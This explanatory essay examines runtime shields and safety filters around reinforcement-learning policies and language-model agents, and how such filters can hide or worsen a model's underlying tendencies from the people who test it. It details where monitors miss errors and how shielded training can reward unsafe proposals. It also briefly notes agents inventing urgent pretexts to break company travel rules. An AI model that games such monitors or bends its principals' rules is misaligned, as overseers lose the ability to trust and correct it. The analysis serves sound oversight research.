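# Whether runtime shields leave a model's underlying dispositions unchanged or make them worse

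## What are a runtime shield and a model's disposition?

A runtime shield is a component outside an AI model that checks each action the model proposes and blocks or corrects unsafe ones before they take effect. Roboticists usually call it a safety filter. The idea comes from control engineering, and researchers applied it to machine learning around 2017. Developers now put shields around language models that book travel, edit files and run commands.

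A shielded system can behave well while the model inside it keeps proposing harmful actions. Whether the model's own tendencies stay the same, get worse or improve behind the shield depends on how the model learns.

### A drone that learns

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, explains it with a delivery drone that flies over a city map divided into cells. The cell the drone occupies is its state. Its actions are to fly north, east, south or west, and wind makes their results uncertain. In one cell near a building, flying north works with probability p; otherwise, the wind carries the drone into the building. After each move the drone receives a number called a reward. In the overview's first demonstration, the reward is positive for reaching the destination, negative for a collision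 and slightly negative for every step, to encourage short routes.

The drone's policy is the rule, learned in training, by which it chooses an action in each state. Written π(a|s), it gives the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A crash lowers this sum, but the formula does not rule crashes out, and a drone that learns from rewards alone has to hit some buildings to learn how much a crash lowers it.

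A shield uses a model of the environment, prepared in advance, that the drone does not have. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the drone takes that action and behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits the action if its risk is no higher than a threshold δ. Because this risk includes what could happen after the action, a strict shield also keeps the drone out of cells where nothing has gone wrong yet but the wind could force a collision on the next move. The drone then experiences neither crashes nor the situations close to them.

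### Three ways to intervene

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort shields by what they do to the action.

In action masking, the shield gives the policy a list of the actions whose risk is at or below δ before the policy chooses. The policy then picks from that list. Near the building, the drone's list might contain only south and west. The policy still makes the final choice, but it can't propose a forbidden action.

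Action replacement lets the policy choose first. The shield lets a safe action through and replaces an unsafe one with another action, which may be unrelated to the original. The replacement can be a random safe action, or the shield can hand over to a backup controller, a trusted fallback that might simply brake or land. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a case from May 2016 in which a human was in the policy's place. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Engineers call the general practice runtime assurance, and aviation has standards for it.

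In action projection, the shield executes the safe action closest to the one proposed. This requires a measure of distance between actions, so projection suits speeds and steering angles better than discrete choices such as north or east. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses this kind of filter on teams of small robots. For robots that set their speed directly, the filter requires ḣ + αh ≥ 0, where h is the distance between a robot and the buffer zone around an obstacle. This means that h may shrink no faster than α times its current value. If α is 1 per second, a robot two metres from the buffer may approach at up to two metres per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at up to half a metre per second, and a robot at the edge may not approach at all. If a robot two metres away proposes to drive straight at the obstacle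 at three, five or ten metres per second, the filter reduces each of these speeds to two, so a learner that sees only the results cannot tell the proposals apart. Researchers call this action aliasing.

Some filters combine methods. The one in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the nearest action it can certify as safe and switches to a fallback policy if the search fails.

### From the Simplex architecture to shielded learning

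Industrial plants in the 1990s often kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) proposed the Simplex architecture, which runs the new software, monitors the machine it controls, and keeps a trusted safety controller ready to take over. At demonstrations they invited the audience to insert bugs into a program balancing an inverted pendulum, and the pendulum stayed under control. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The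 777's sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can stabilise.

None of these controllers learned from its corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) changed that by placing a shield around a learner, an idea it took from a 2015 paper on enforcing rules in reactive systems. Its method computes the shield automatically from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, by solving a game in which the environment plays against the system. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres. Its valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds and can let in two litres a second, so the shield blocks it from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

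Shielding a learner raised a new problem, which was how to assign rewards when the shield executes a different action from the one the learner proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues gave two options. The learner can record a punishment for the unsafe proposal, though they saw no guarantee that the final policy would never make such proposals. Or it can credit the proposal with the reward that the executed action earned, in which case, they wrote, "the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". They concluded that the shield has to stay on after training under either option. In their experiments with grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster. They did not test a trained policy without its shield.

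### Shields around language models

A language model has a policy too. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). When the model works as an agent, the action is a whole tool call, which is a structured request to another program, such as a request to book a flight or delete a file.

Guided decoding is the counterpart of masking, in which software restricts the tokens a model can choose as it writes. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built a shield for agents that must follow written procedures, such as a company's travel rules. Without the shield, agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class. One version of the shield masks the tokens of unsafe tool calls and makes those of useful calls more likely, which requires access to the model's token probabilities. For developers without that access, another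 version blocks the unsafe call once the model has finished writing it and explains why in text.

Output classifiers check a finished answer and withhold it if it breaks a rule, often replacing it with a stock refusal. This is action replacement with a simple fallback. *AgentWall* (2026) describes NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall as mainly filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and contrasts them with checks on tool calls, file operations and shell commands just before they run.

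Such permission checks come closest to the robotic shield, because they intercept actions in the ordinary sense. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists common forms, namely permissions for each tool, spending caps, and human approval for irreversible steps. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) design a filter that always allows a HALT action, which hands control to a human as the backup controller. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It can also search for a nearby call that keeps the user's intent and provably satisfies the rules, which amounts to projection with tool calls instead of speeds.

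A drone's shield can come with a proof, though the proof is only as good as the model of the environment it relies on. The parallel with language models is loose here because many of their guardrails are themselves language models, whose verdicts can be unreliable, as Anand and colleagues point out. The term "supervisor" can obscure this difference. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), a "supervisor" in the language-model literature is often an auxiliary critic rather than a certified controller.

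### What the policy would do on its own

A policy's disposition is what it would propose across situations, including those the shield normally keeps it out of. To measure it, researchers turn the shield off in a simulator or sandbox, where nothing can come to harm, and observe what the policy does. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with and without a guard. The agents executed no forbidden calls with the guard on and at least 33 with it off. Those 33 calls are evidence about the models themselves, whereas the zero describes the guarded system.

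Baheri and Wei's filter makes safe outcomes almost independent of the model's disposition. They prove a limit on the probability of harm that holds for any controller behind the filter, even the worst possible one, provided that their assumptions about the environment hold. In tests with the filter, seven controllers, six of them built on open-weights models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. Developers can also swap in a new model without redoing the calculation, which Baheri and Wei present as an advantage. This is useful for deployment, but it also means that nobody can judge how careful a model is from a record of safe outcomes behind the filter.

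We would learn more from a log of the proposals made with the shield on, but it covers only the states that arise under the shield. With the shield off, the drone's first bad proposal takes effect and may put it in a cell it never visited in training, where its next choice depends on how its neural network extrapolates from other cells. Gadipudi and colleagues identify this gap in their robots. The filter keeps near-collision states out of the training data, and the unfiltered policy may reach them. Under masking, the log contains even less information because the policy cannot propose a forbidden move.

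Shields that return their reasons as text make a model's disposition harder to measure. Sankar and colleagues found that models repeat blocked calls less often when they receive this feedback. The feedback becomes part of the model's input, so the same policy, with unchanged weights, is responding to a different situation.

A system can have a disposition without wanting anything. Glass is fragile without wanting to break, and the F-16 pilot didn't want to crash, though the dive would have continued without the automatic system. One of Baheri and Wei's test controllers picks its actions at random, and it has a disposition as much as any language model does. A system has a worse disposition if the actions it proposes would do more harm, or do harm more often, if nothing stopped them.

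### Four arrangements and three worries

Phrases like "adding guardrails" or "training with a shield" cover arrangements with quite different effects on the model.

The simplest approach is to add the shield after training. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a shield that corrects actions after the policy proposes them works with a fixed policy, and that the policy needs no information about the shield. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies this approach to language-model agents, with a filter that corrects the actions of any base model without retraining it.

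Other developers train the policy with a shield in place and keep the same shield at deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) both use this approach. The second paper cites earlier reports that a policy that does not account for its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions.

A shield can also be used only during training. Gadipudi and colleagues removed theirs afterwards for practical reasons. The shield needs every robot's state and proposed action, and its calculation for twenty robots takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each control step. The policy alone takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

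Finally, developers can reuse a shield's outputs as training data. This is a form of distillation, which means training a policy to reproduce another system's outputs. Gadipudi and colleagues also do this, so their project fits two of the arrangements. They train the policy on the safe actions the robots executed and on the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision states.

These arrangements raise three worries. The first is hiding, where people fail to notice bad proposals because the shield stops those proposals from having visible consequences. The second is altered reinforcement, where the shield changes which rewards follow which proposals, so training strengthens different tendencies. The third is dependence. A policy shows shield dependence if it trained with a shield and does clearly worse in safety or success without it. An organisation can also become dependent if it stops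 maintaining other safeguards.

| Arrangement | Hiding | Altered reinforcement | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield added after training | Yes | No, as long as the weights stay fixed | In the organisation only |
| Shield in training and deployment | Yes | Yes | Possible, but invisible until the shield fails or someone turns it off |
| Shield in training only | Yes, until its removal | Yes | Possible, and visible at deployment |
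| Shielded outputs as training data | Yes, if the data leave out the original proposals | Yes, usually on purpose | Possible in states the data do not cover |

Whether a disposition has become "worse" depends on what it is compared with. For a shield added after training, the natural baseline is the same model just before the shield was added. Adding the shield doesn't change the weights, so the disposition is unchanged, though it can change later if someone trains the model further on data gathered behind the shield. A policy that learned behind a shield from the start has no earlier trained version, so researchers have to compare it with a policy trained without a shield or with one trained to be safe in some other way. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. For example, a drone trained behind a shield might be more reckless than one that learned from its crashes, but safer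 than one trained with a badly chosen penalty.

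## What can a shield hide from the people who test and run a model?

If a developer shields a finished model and never trains it again, the model's disposition stays the same, but the evidence about it changes. People who watch the system see the actions it executes. How often those actions cause harm depends on both how often the model proposes something unsafe and how often the shield misses it.

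A shield can hide a worsening disposition from people who look only at how often harm occurs. Suppose a model makes unsafe proposals in 5% of cases and the filter misses 1% of them. In 100,000 cases, the model makes 5,000 unsafe proposals and 50 get through. The developer then switches to a new model that makes unsafe proposals in 20% of cases and a better filter that misses only 0.2% of them. In 100,000 cases, the new model makes 20,000 unsafe proposals and 40 get through. Harm has fallen by a fifth, although the new model makes unsafe proposals four times as often. In an experiment with the game Snake, a shield likewise made differently trained agents look alike.

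If p is the rate of unsafe proposals and m is the share the shield misses, the harm rate is p × m. Someone who knows only the harm rate can't work out p. Harm rates this low also take many cases to compare. An observer would need about 360,000 cases from each system before the gap between harm rates of 0.05% and 0.04% was twice its standard error, a common rough test for telling a real difference from chance. With the shields off, about 40 cases from each model would be enough to distinguish unsafe proposal rates of 5% and 20%.

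Someone who cares only about harm should still prefer the second system, as long as its shield always runs. But real shields don't always run. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements for the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot must be able to turn it off. Whenever a shield is off, the harm rate rises to p, which is 5% for the first model and 20% for the second. If the shields are off in one case in 1,500, the second system loses its advantage. At one case in 1,000, it does more harm than the first, with a harm rate of 0.060% against 0.055%.

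### When misses cluster

The multiplication gives the right answer only if m describes this model's unsafe proposals in the situations the model will actually meet. Developers would prefer to measure the filter once and reuse the number, but *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution illusory. Although estimating the two rates separately takes much less testing than measuring accidents directly, the estimate for the monitor may not remain valid when the controller changes, because a monitor handles some hazards better than others and each controller produces its own mixture of hazards.

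Suppose the 5% policy makes blatant errors in 4.75% of cases, which the filter always catches, and subtle errors in 0.25%, of which the filter misses a fifth. The filter's average miss rate is 1% and harm occurs in 0.05% of cases, as before. Retraining then removes every blatant error and leaves the subtle ones. The policy now makes a twentieth as many unsafe proposals, and a developer who multiplies the new 0.25% by the old 1% will expect harm in 0.0025% of cases. The true figure is still 0.05%, because retraining removed only errors that the filter would have caught, which raised the miss rate from 1% to 20% without any change to the filter.

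Clustered misses also make the filter harder to test. If nearly all the misses come from one kind of situation, the filter will look almost perfect on a test set that leaves that situation out.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car. They saved a neural network at five points as it learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The safety monitor used non-learned code and a laser sensor to trigger emergency braking. Each saved version of the network attempted 2,400 trips without the monitor, and each trip ended when the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same trips with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before a crash, and measured its coverage, the share of crashes it prevented (1 − m). The table compares the second and fifth versions, the two safest without the monitor.

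| Traffic | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage of the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Under all four conditions, the fifth version of the driver was safer than the second on its own but more dangerous when combined with the monitor. With twice the vehicles, it crashed 26% less often alone and 18% more often with the monitor. Reusing the coverage measured on the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's accident rate by an average of 39% across the four conditions.

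These numbers come from a crude car that crashed far more often than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues use them only to show that the effect exists. Every version was still safer with the monitor than without it. With the monitor, the fifth version was also safer than the first, so training helped over the whole run. But the experiment shows that a system's record can get worse while the policy inside it improves, and the reverse can also happen.

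Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the whole system again after every change to the learned part, but Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers need not repeat the verification when the primary controller changes. They disagree mostly because they have different kinds of shield in mind. Hobbs and colleagues mean a mechanism with a proof that it keeps the system safe whatever the controller does, and the car's monitor had no such proof. Baheri and Wei's limit on the probability of harm does have one, and if the proof holds, no change in the mixture of unsafe proposals can break the limit.

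Some shields lack this kind of guarantee even though they appear to have it. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) examine a popular rule that simulates the untrusted controller a short time ahead and switches to the backup if the simulation ends in an unsafe state. They show that this switch can come too late. Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and its shield looks one second ahead. At 8 metres per second, the shield takes control 8 metres from a wall, and the car needs 6.4 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, it takes control 20 metres away, but the car needs 40. The rule works for any policy that stays below 10 metres per second and fails for a faster one, so a clean record with a slow policy does not show that the shield will work with its successor. Engineers can fix this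 by switching while the backup can still recover, although Miller and colleagues show that this sometimes interrupts the untrusted controller unnecessarily.

Most guardrails on language models resemble the simulated car's monitor more than a proven filter. They recognise some kinds of harmful output better than others, so a miss rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

### What an intervention log can reveal

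A shield that checks a model's proposals can also record them, so developers can judge the model by more than the harm it causes. In the opening example, the first filter would intervene in 4.95% of cases and the second in 19.96%. Developers could see from the log the difference in disposition that the harm rates concealed.

Runtime assurance already uses such records. Auto GCAS, for example, must record data about every activation. Hobbs and colleagues compare different shields around the same controller by measuring how long the backup is in control and how far it changes the original command. A developer can use the same measures to compare different controllers under the same shield.

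False alarms complicate the comparison. If the filter also blocks a share f of the safe proposals, the intervention rate is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. Assuming no misses, a rate of 20% could come from a policy that makes unsafe proposals 20% of the time and a filter with no false alarms, or from a policy that makes them 5% of the time and a filter that blocks about 16% of safe proposals. A stricter filter often misses fewer unsafe proposals but blocks more safe ones, so interventions can rise after a filter upgrade even though the model is the same.

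In the simulated car, false alarms probably outnumbered real hazards. With the second version of the driver in default traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.7% of time steps, at ten steps a second. Even at the car's top speed of 50 kilometres an hour, that is about five false-alarm steps per kilometre, compared with one crash every two kilometres for the driver alone. Several of those steps may belong to a single long alarm, but a raw count of alarms would still be a poor measure of the driver. The false-alarm rate also depended on the driver. With the same monitor, it roughly doubled between the first version and the fifth in the two conditions with extra vehicles.

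Someone therefore has to check a sample of the blocked proposals, and a sample of the allowed ones to find any the shield should have blocked. This is harder when the shield is opaque. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield is often a huge table of permitted actions without reasons. Their method produces small decision trees that classify states as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe and explain which actions the shield allows. In one example, the state is critical because an obstacle is between three and ten metres away, and only braking is safe because the obstacle is less than five metres away. The trees explain the shield, not the policy, but they could help a reviewer decide whether an intervention was justified.

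The same categories could also provide some evidence under action masking, where the log has no blocked proposals. A critical state is one in which some actions are too risky and others are not. If two masked policies do the same task in the same environment, the one that enters critical states more often is choosing actions that bring it closer to danger.

Even a carefully reviewed log leaves out the situations that the shield prevents, and some designs record less than others. A monitor may track only the aircraft's motion and not the controller's output, which leaves no record of the commands the controller proposed. Many backup controllers also stay in charge until some release condition holds, so the log may show one activation however many bad commands the original controller would have issued in that time. Frequent, justified interventions are therefore good evidence of a bad disposition,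 but a log with few interventions is weaker evidence of a good one, because a lenient filter or easy conditions would produce the same log.

### How aviation treats the inner controller

The Simplex architecture keeps a simple, trusted controller on standby for software that engineers cannot fully verify. In aviation, this idea is now a formal standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM. Engineers usually call it F3269, and it is mainly for unmanned aircraft.

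Traditional certification relies on design-time assurance, which is evidence gathered before flight that each piece of hardware and software will do its job. F3269 offers an alternative for a "complex function", its term for any component, such as a machine-learning autopilot or a part from the car industry, that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. Designers surround the complex function with four trusted components. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a recovery function provides a safe alternative, and a switch selects which output reaches the aircraft.

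The burden of proof moves to these trusted components. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues were members of the group that revised the standard, and their paper *ASTM F3269* explains that if the complex function's job would normally demand the highest assurance level, the components around it need that level. Designers must also work out the system's coverage, the set of operating conditions where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. The standard requires them to use the system only within that set.

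The inner controller can then enter service with much less evidence behind it. Hobbs and colleagues call it a significant benefit that engineers don't have to design this controller to traditional safety standards. ASTM adds that developers can use components whose source code is unavailable, and that costs are lower because developers can redesign the complex function quickly during and after certification. An aircraft could therefore keep its approval while its autopilot's disposition changes several times.

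Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance does not replace "some level of confidence" in the primary controller. In F3269, ASTM warns designers not to use it to make up for poor design of the complex function. The warning is worded with "should", which marks a recommendation in the standard, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement, so a designer could comply with F3269 while ignoring the warning.

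Nagarajan and colleagues cite an earlier argument, made about autopilots for light aircraft, that certifiers need not treat the complex function entirely as a black box and so could give developers partial credit for assurance work already done on it.

### Do developers and pilots take less care behind a shield?

In at least one case, designers added a shield partly so that people could take less care. The Robotarium is a laboratory that lets outsiders submit code over the internet to control a swarm of small robots. Hobbs and colleagues explain that checking each program in advance would take the staff too long and would unnecessarily burden users with making their code correct, so a filter prevents collisions instead. This seems sensible for small robots in a twelve-by-fourteen-foot arena, but less so for a passenger aircraft, where the shield might be off at the wrong moment.

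Developers also have a reason to keep improving a shielded controller, because each intervention interrupts the job, and frequent switching can wear out machinery or alarm passengers. This pressure depends on how often the shield intervenes, so it does little about a rare proposal that would be catastrophic. One extra intervention a year causes almost no disruption. The worry that teams test a controller less thoroughly once it has a shield is plausible, but it rests on their incentives. Hobbs and colleagues, ASTM, and Nagarajan and colleagues give no measurements of whether this happens.

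The designers of Auto GCAS assumed that pilots would keep flying as they had before. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) warn that a pilot who believes the system will always save the aircraft might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. They also worried about a pair of arrows on the pilot's display that move together as the system gets closer to activating. The arrows help pilots understand the system, but they also show how much closer to the ground a pilot can go.

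The study behind this warning consisted of a survey and interviews with 15 test pilots. The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability and a recovery manoeuvre that resembled their own training. The researchers did not compare how the pilots flew with and without the system, so the more aggressive flying is a possibility they raised but did not measure.

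Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They found that pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism about it. They also found, unexpectedly, that the display cue could change how pilots fly on operations. This fits the earlier concern, but it too comes from interviews.

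There is little measured evidence on reliance. A stronger study would use flight records from before and after the system was introduced to compare how low and how steeply the same pilots flew on similar missions. Even then, the results would apply only loosely to an AI model. A pilot who knows about the shield can change habits because of it, but a model with fixed weights keeps the same policy, so it is the people who test and run the model who may come to rely on the shield.

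Too little trust is also a problem, because users may turn the shield off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. A shield that annoys its users may therefore be off more often than its designers planned, and by the arithmetic at the start of this section, it takes few such cases for the inner controller's disposition to matter.

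### Testing language models with safeguards on and off

Testers can estimate how much harm users will face by running tests with the safeguards on, and can gather evidence about the model itself by running tests with them off. Sankar and colleagues tested their tool-using agents both ways.

Developers can improve such a pair of tests by using the replay method from the simulated car. They save the unsafe proposals that a model makes with its safeguards off, then run them through the filter. This measures the filter's miss rate on that model's own mistakes, which is the rate to use in the multiplication. For an agent that works in many steps, the result is only approximate, because a blocked call would have changed what the agent did next.

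Testers also need to know which safeguards are running. Suppose a developer offers a chatbot on its website and through an interface that other companies use to build it into their products. Some safeguards run only on the website. Testers who use the interface find errors in 30% of answers, and the developer replies that the missing safeguards explain the result.

The testers can check this by asking the same questions on the website at the same time. If the chatbot gets about 30% wrong there too, the missing safeguards were probably not the main cause. If it does clearly better, the developer is right, but people who use the chatbot through another company's product would still face the higher error rate, and a test on the website alone would not have shown it.

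## What does a learner record when a shield changes its action?

A shield used during training changes the experience a policy learns from. The effect depends on what the learning algorithm records each time the shield intervenes.

At each step, a learner ordinarily records the state, the action the policy chose, the reward and the next state. The algorithm then, roughly, makes that action more likely if the outcome was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. When a shield changes the action, the algorithm could record the outcome with either the action the policy chose or the one the shield substituted. For example, if the delivery drone's policy chooses to fly north into a building and the shield sends the drone west, the algorithm could record the outcome of flying west with either "north" or "west".

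Alshiekh and colleagues gave two options. The learner can record "north" with the reward for flying west, which Krasowski and colleagues call the naive method, or record "north" with a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues list two more. The learner can record "west" with the reward it earned, or make two records, one of "north" with a penalty and one of "west" without. Masking avoids this choice because the proposed and executed actions are always the same.

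### An example with two actions

Suppose a policy proposes an unsafe action U with probability p and a safe action S otherwise. Training adjusts a single number θ, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so raising θ makes U more likely. S earns a reward of 1, and U earns −8 when there is no shield.

The expected reward is p·r_U + (1 − p)·r_S, where r_U and r_S are the rewards that the algorithm records for proposals U and S. Its slope with respect to θ, the policy gradient, is p(1 − p)(r_U − r_S), so training raises θ when r_U is greater than r_S and lowers it when r_U is smaller. The last column of the table shows the policy's chance of proposing U once any shield or mask is removed, after 1,000 average updates with a step size of 0.01, starting from 50%.

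| Arrangement | Reward recorded for U | Gradient | Chance of U after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −8 | −9p(1 − p) | 1.2% |
| Shield replaces U with S | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Same, with a penalty of 1 | 0 | −p(1 − p) | 13% |
| Backup controller takes over and earns 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.5p(1 − p) | 75% |
| Mask removes U | None | 0 | 50% |

When the shield replaces U with S and the algorithm credits the proposal, proposing U does no harm, so training gives the policy no reason to avoid it. The disposition is no worse than it was before training, but the policy is about forty times as likely to propose U as one trained without a shield. The updates to θ are zero only on average. Chance can still push θ up or down, so some training runs may end with more unsafe proposals than they started with.

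A penalty again trains the policy to avoid U. With a penalty of 9, the gradient would be the same as in the first row, and the policy would learn the same behavior without an accident.

The backup controller earns more reward than the policy can by choosing S. It might, for example, fly a better route than any the policy has learned. Proposing U triggers the backup, so training reinforces proposing U. This leaves the policy with a worse disposition than it had before training, and worse than it would have learned without a shield. A penalty corrects this only if it is larger than 0.5, the backup's advantage over S.

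### Recording the executed action

If the algorithm records the executed action instead, every record in the example lists S with a reward of 1. These records change the policy only if the baseline b, the algorithm's estimate of the reward, differs from 1. A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies 1 − b by the slope of the recorded action's log-probability. For S that slope is −p, so the update is −p(1 − b).

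With a baseline of 0, the update lowers θ, and the chance of U falls to about 10% after 1,000 steps. But every record has a reward of 1, so if the algorithm learns its baseline from experience, the baseline soon reaches 1 and the updates stop. If the baseline is too high, say 1.5, the update becomes +0.5p and makes U more likely. A baseline normally has no effect on the average update, because its pushes towards U and towards S cancel out when the recorded actions are the ones the policy drew. Here they don't cancel, because the shield has turned every U into an S.

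Some algorithms instead store an estimated value for each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. If they record only executed actions, the estimate for U never changes. A policy whose estimate for U starts at 0 will come to prefer S, while one whose estimate starts at 2 will keep proposing U indefinitely. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this in the game Snake by also updating the values of blocked actions, with a reward of −100 for each. This lets the algorithm learn from fatal moves without the snake making them, which slightly improved its score in training in one setting.

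Researchers give different advice on which action to record. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action the shield chose, because otherwise overwriting an action can break the link between actions and rewards. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, write that on-policy algorithms have to store the proposed action. These algorithms assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions chosen by something else, so they can treat the shield as an expert and store its action, which is close to distillation.

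Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in place, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. Recording the action the policy proposed and subtracting a penalty from the reward gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, both for projection and for replacement with random safe actions. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, most clearly for PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. On-policy algorithms assume that the policy chose the recorded actions. A random replacement violates this assumption more severely than a small correction does, because it is often an action the policy would rarely choose.

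### What masking leaves untaught

Pranger and Könighofer built their shielding toolkit around masks, which it applies at every training step. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain how a mask changes the update. Suppose a policy gives four actions equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%. It picks the first action and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient is +0.75 for the first action's score and −0.25 for each of the others. If a mask forbids the third action, the gradients are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) also derives a zero gradient for forbidden actions, in a factory scheduler.

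The forbidden action's score therefore does not change, but its probability without the mask can, because each probability depends on all the scores. In this example, that probability falls from 25% to about 23% after one full-sized update. A policy that comes to put nearly all its probability on one safe action may rarely propose the forbidden one, even though training never marked it as dangerous. If training does not strongly favor one safe action over the others, the forbidden action remains fairly likely when the mask is removed.

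Huang and Ontañón also tried a variant that picks from the masked list but calculates the update as if there were no mask. This in effect records the executed action, so each rewarded choice also lowers the forbidden action's score. In a small strategy game where agents gather resources, the variant often matched or beat proper masking, but its policy changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for proper masking.

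Penalties did much worse than either. On the smallest map, agents penalized 0.01 for each invalid action collected the full reward of 40. On the next larger map, with 100 squares instead of 16, they averaged 0.5, while masked agents still scored 40. With a penalty of 1, agents earned no reward even on the smallest map. The game accepts orders only for certain units, and a random choice picks one of them one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest. An agent penalized for every invalid order can learn to stop giving orders before it finds any that earn a reward.

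Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify another way negative lessons go wrong. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update in one state also changes its behaviour in others. In their example, an agent must walk along a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so training lowers its probability at every step. By the time the agent reaches the stairs, it is very unlikely to choose the one action it needs. They prove that under certain conditions this probability can shrink exponentially with the number of updates.

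Masking prevents this, but it also removes the network's reason to learn the difference between a corridor and a staircase. Zabounidis and colleagues found that, under masking, the network's internal representations of states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 with those of states where it was invalid. Training the network to predict which actions were valid reduced the correlation to about 0.4. The agent still relied on a mask at deployment, but it scored 43.2 with a mask made from the network's own predictions, compared with 43.9 with the true mask.

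Shared weights also matter where the gradient is zero, as in the two-action example. Even if a shield gives the policy no training signal about U in one state, updates from other states can make U more or less likely there. The overall effect on a real network is therefore hard to predict from the gradient in a single state.

### Action aliasing

Projection shields also cause action aliasing. If a shield limits a robot's speed to 1, proposals of 1.1 and 5 both become 1 and earn the same reward, although 5 might be far more dangerous without the shield.

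Aliasing can also hurt performance. Suppose the best speed is 0.4 and the reward is −(v − 0.4)², where v is the executed speed. Every proposal above the limit of 1 earns −0.36, while a proposal of 0.9 earns −0.25. If the policy varies its proposals randomly around 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of them fall below 1, and the algorithm can learn that slower is better. If it varies them by the same amount around 5, almost none do, so the most extreme proposals are the hardest to unlearn.

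*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways of building such a shield into training. Both use a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Both then use the critic's slope to decide which way to change the policy's output.

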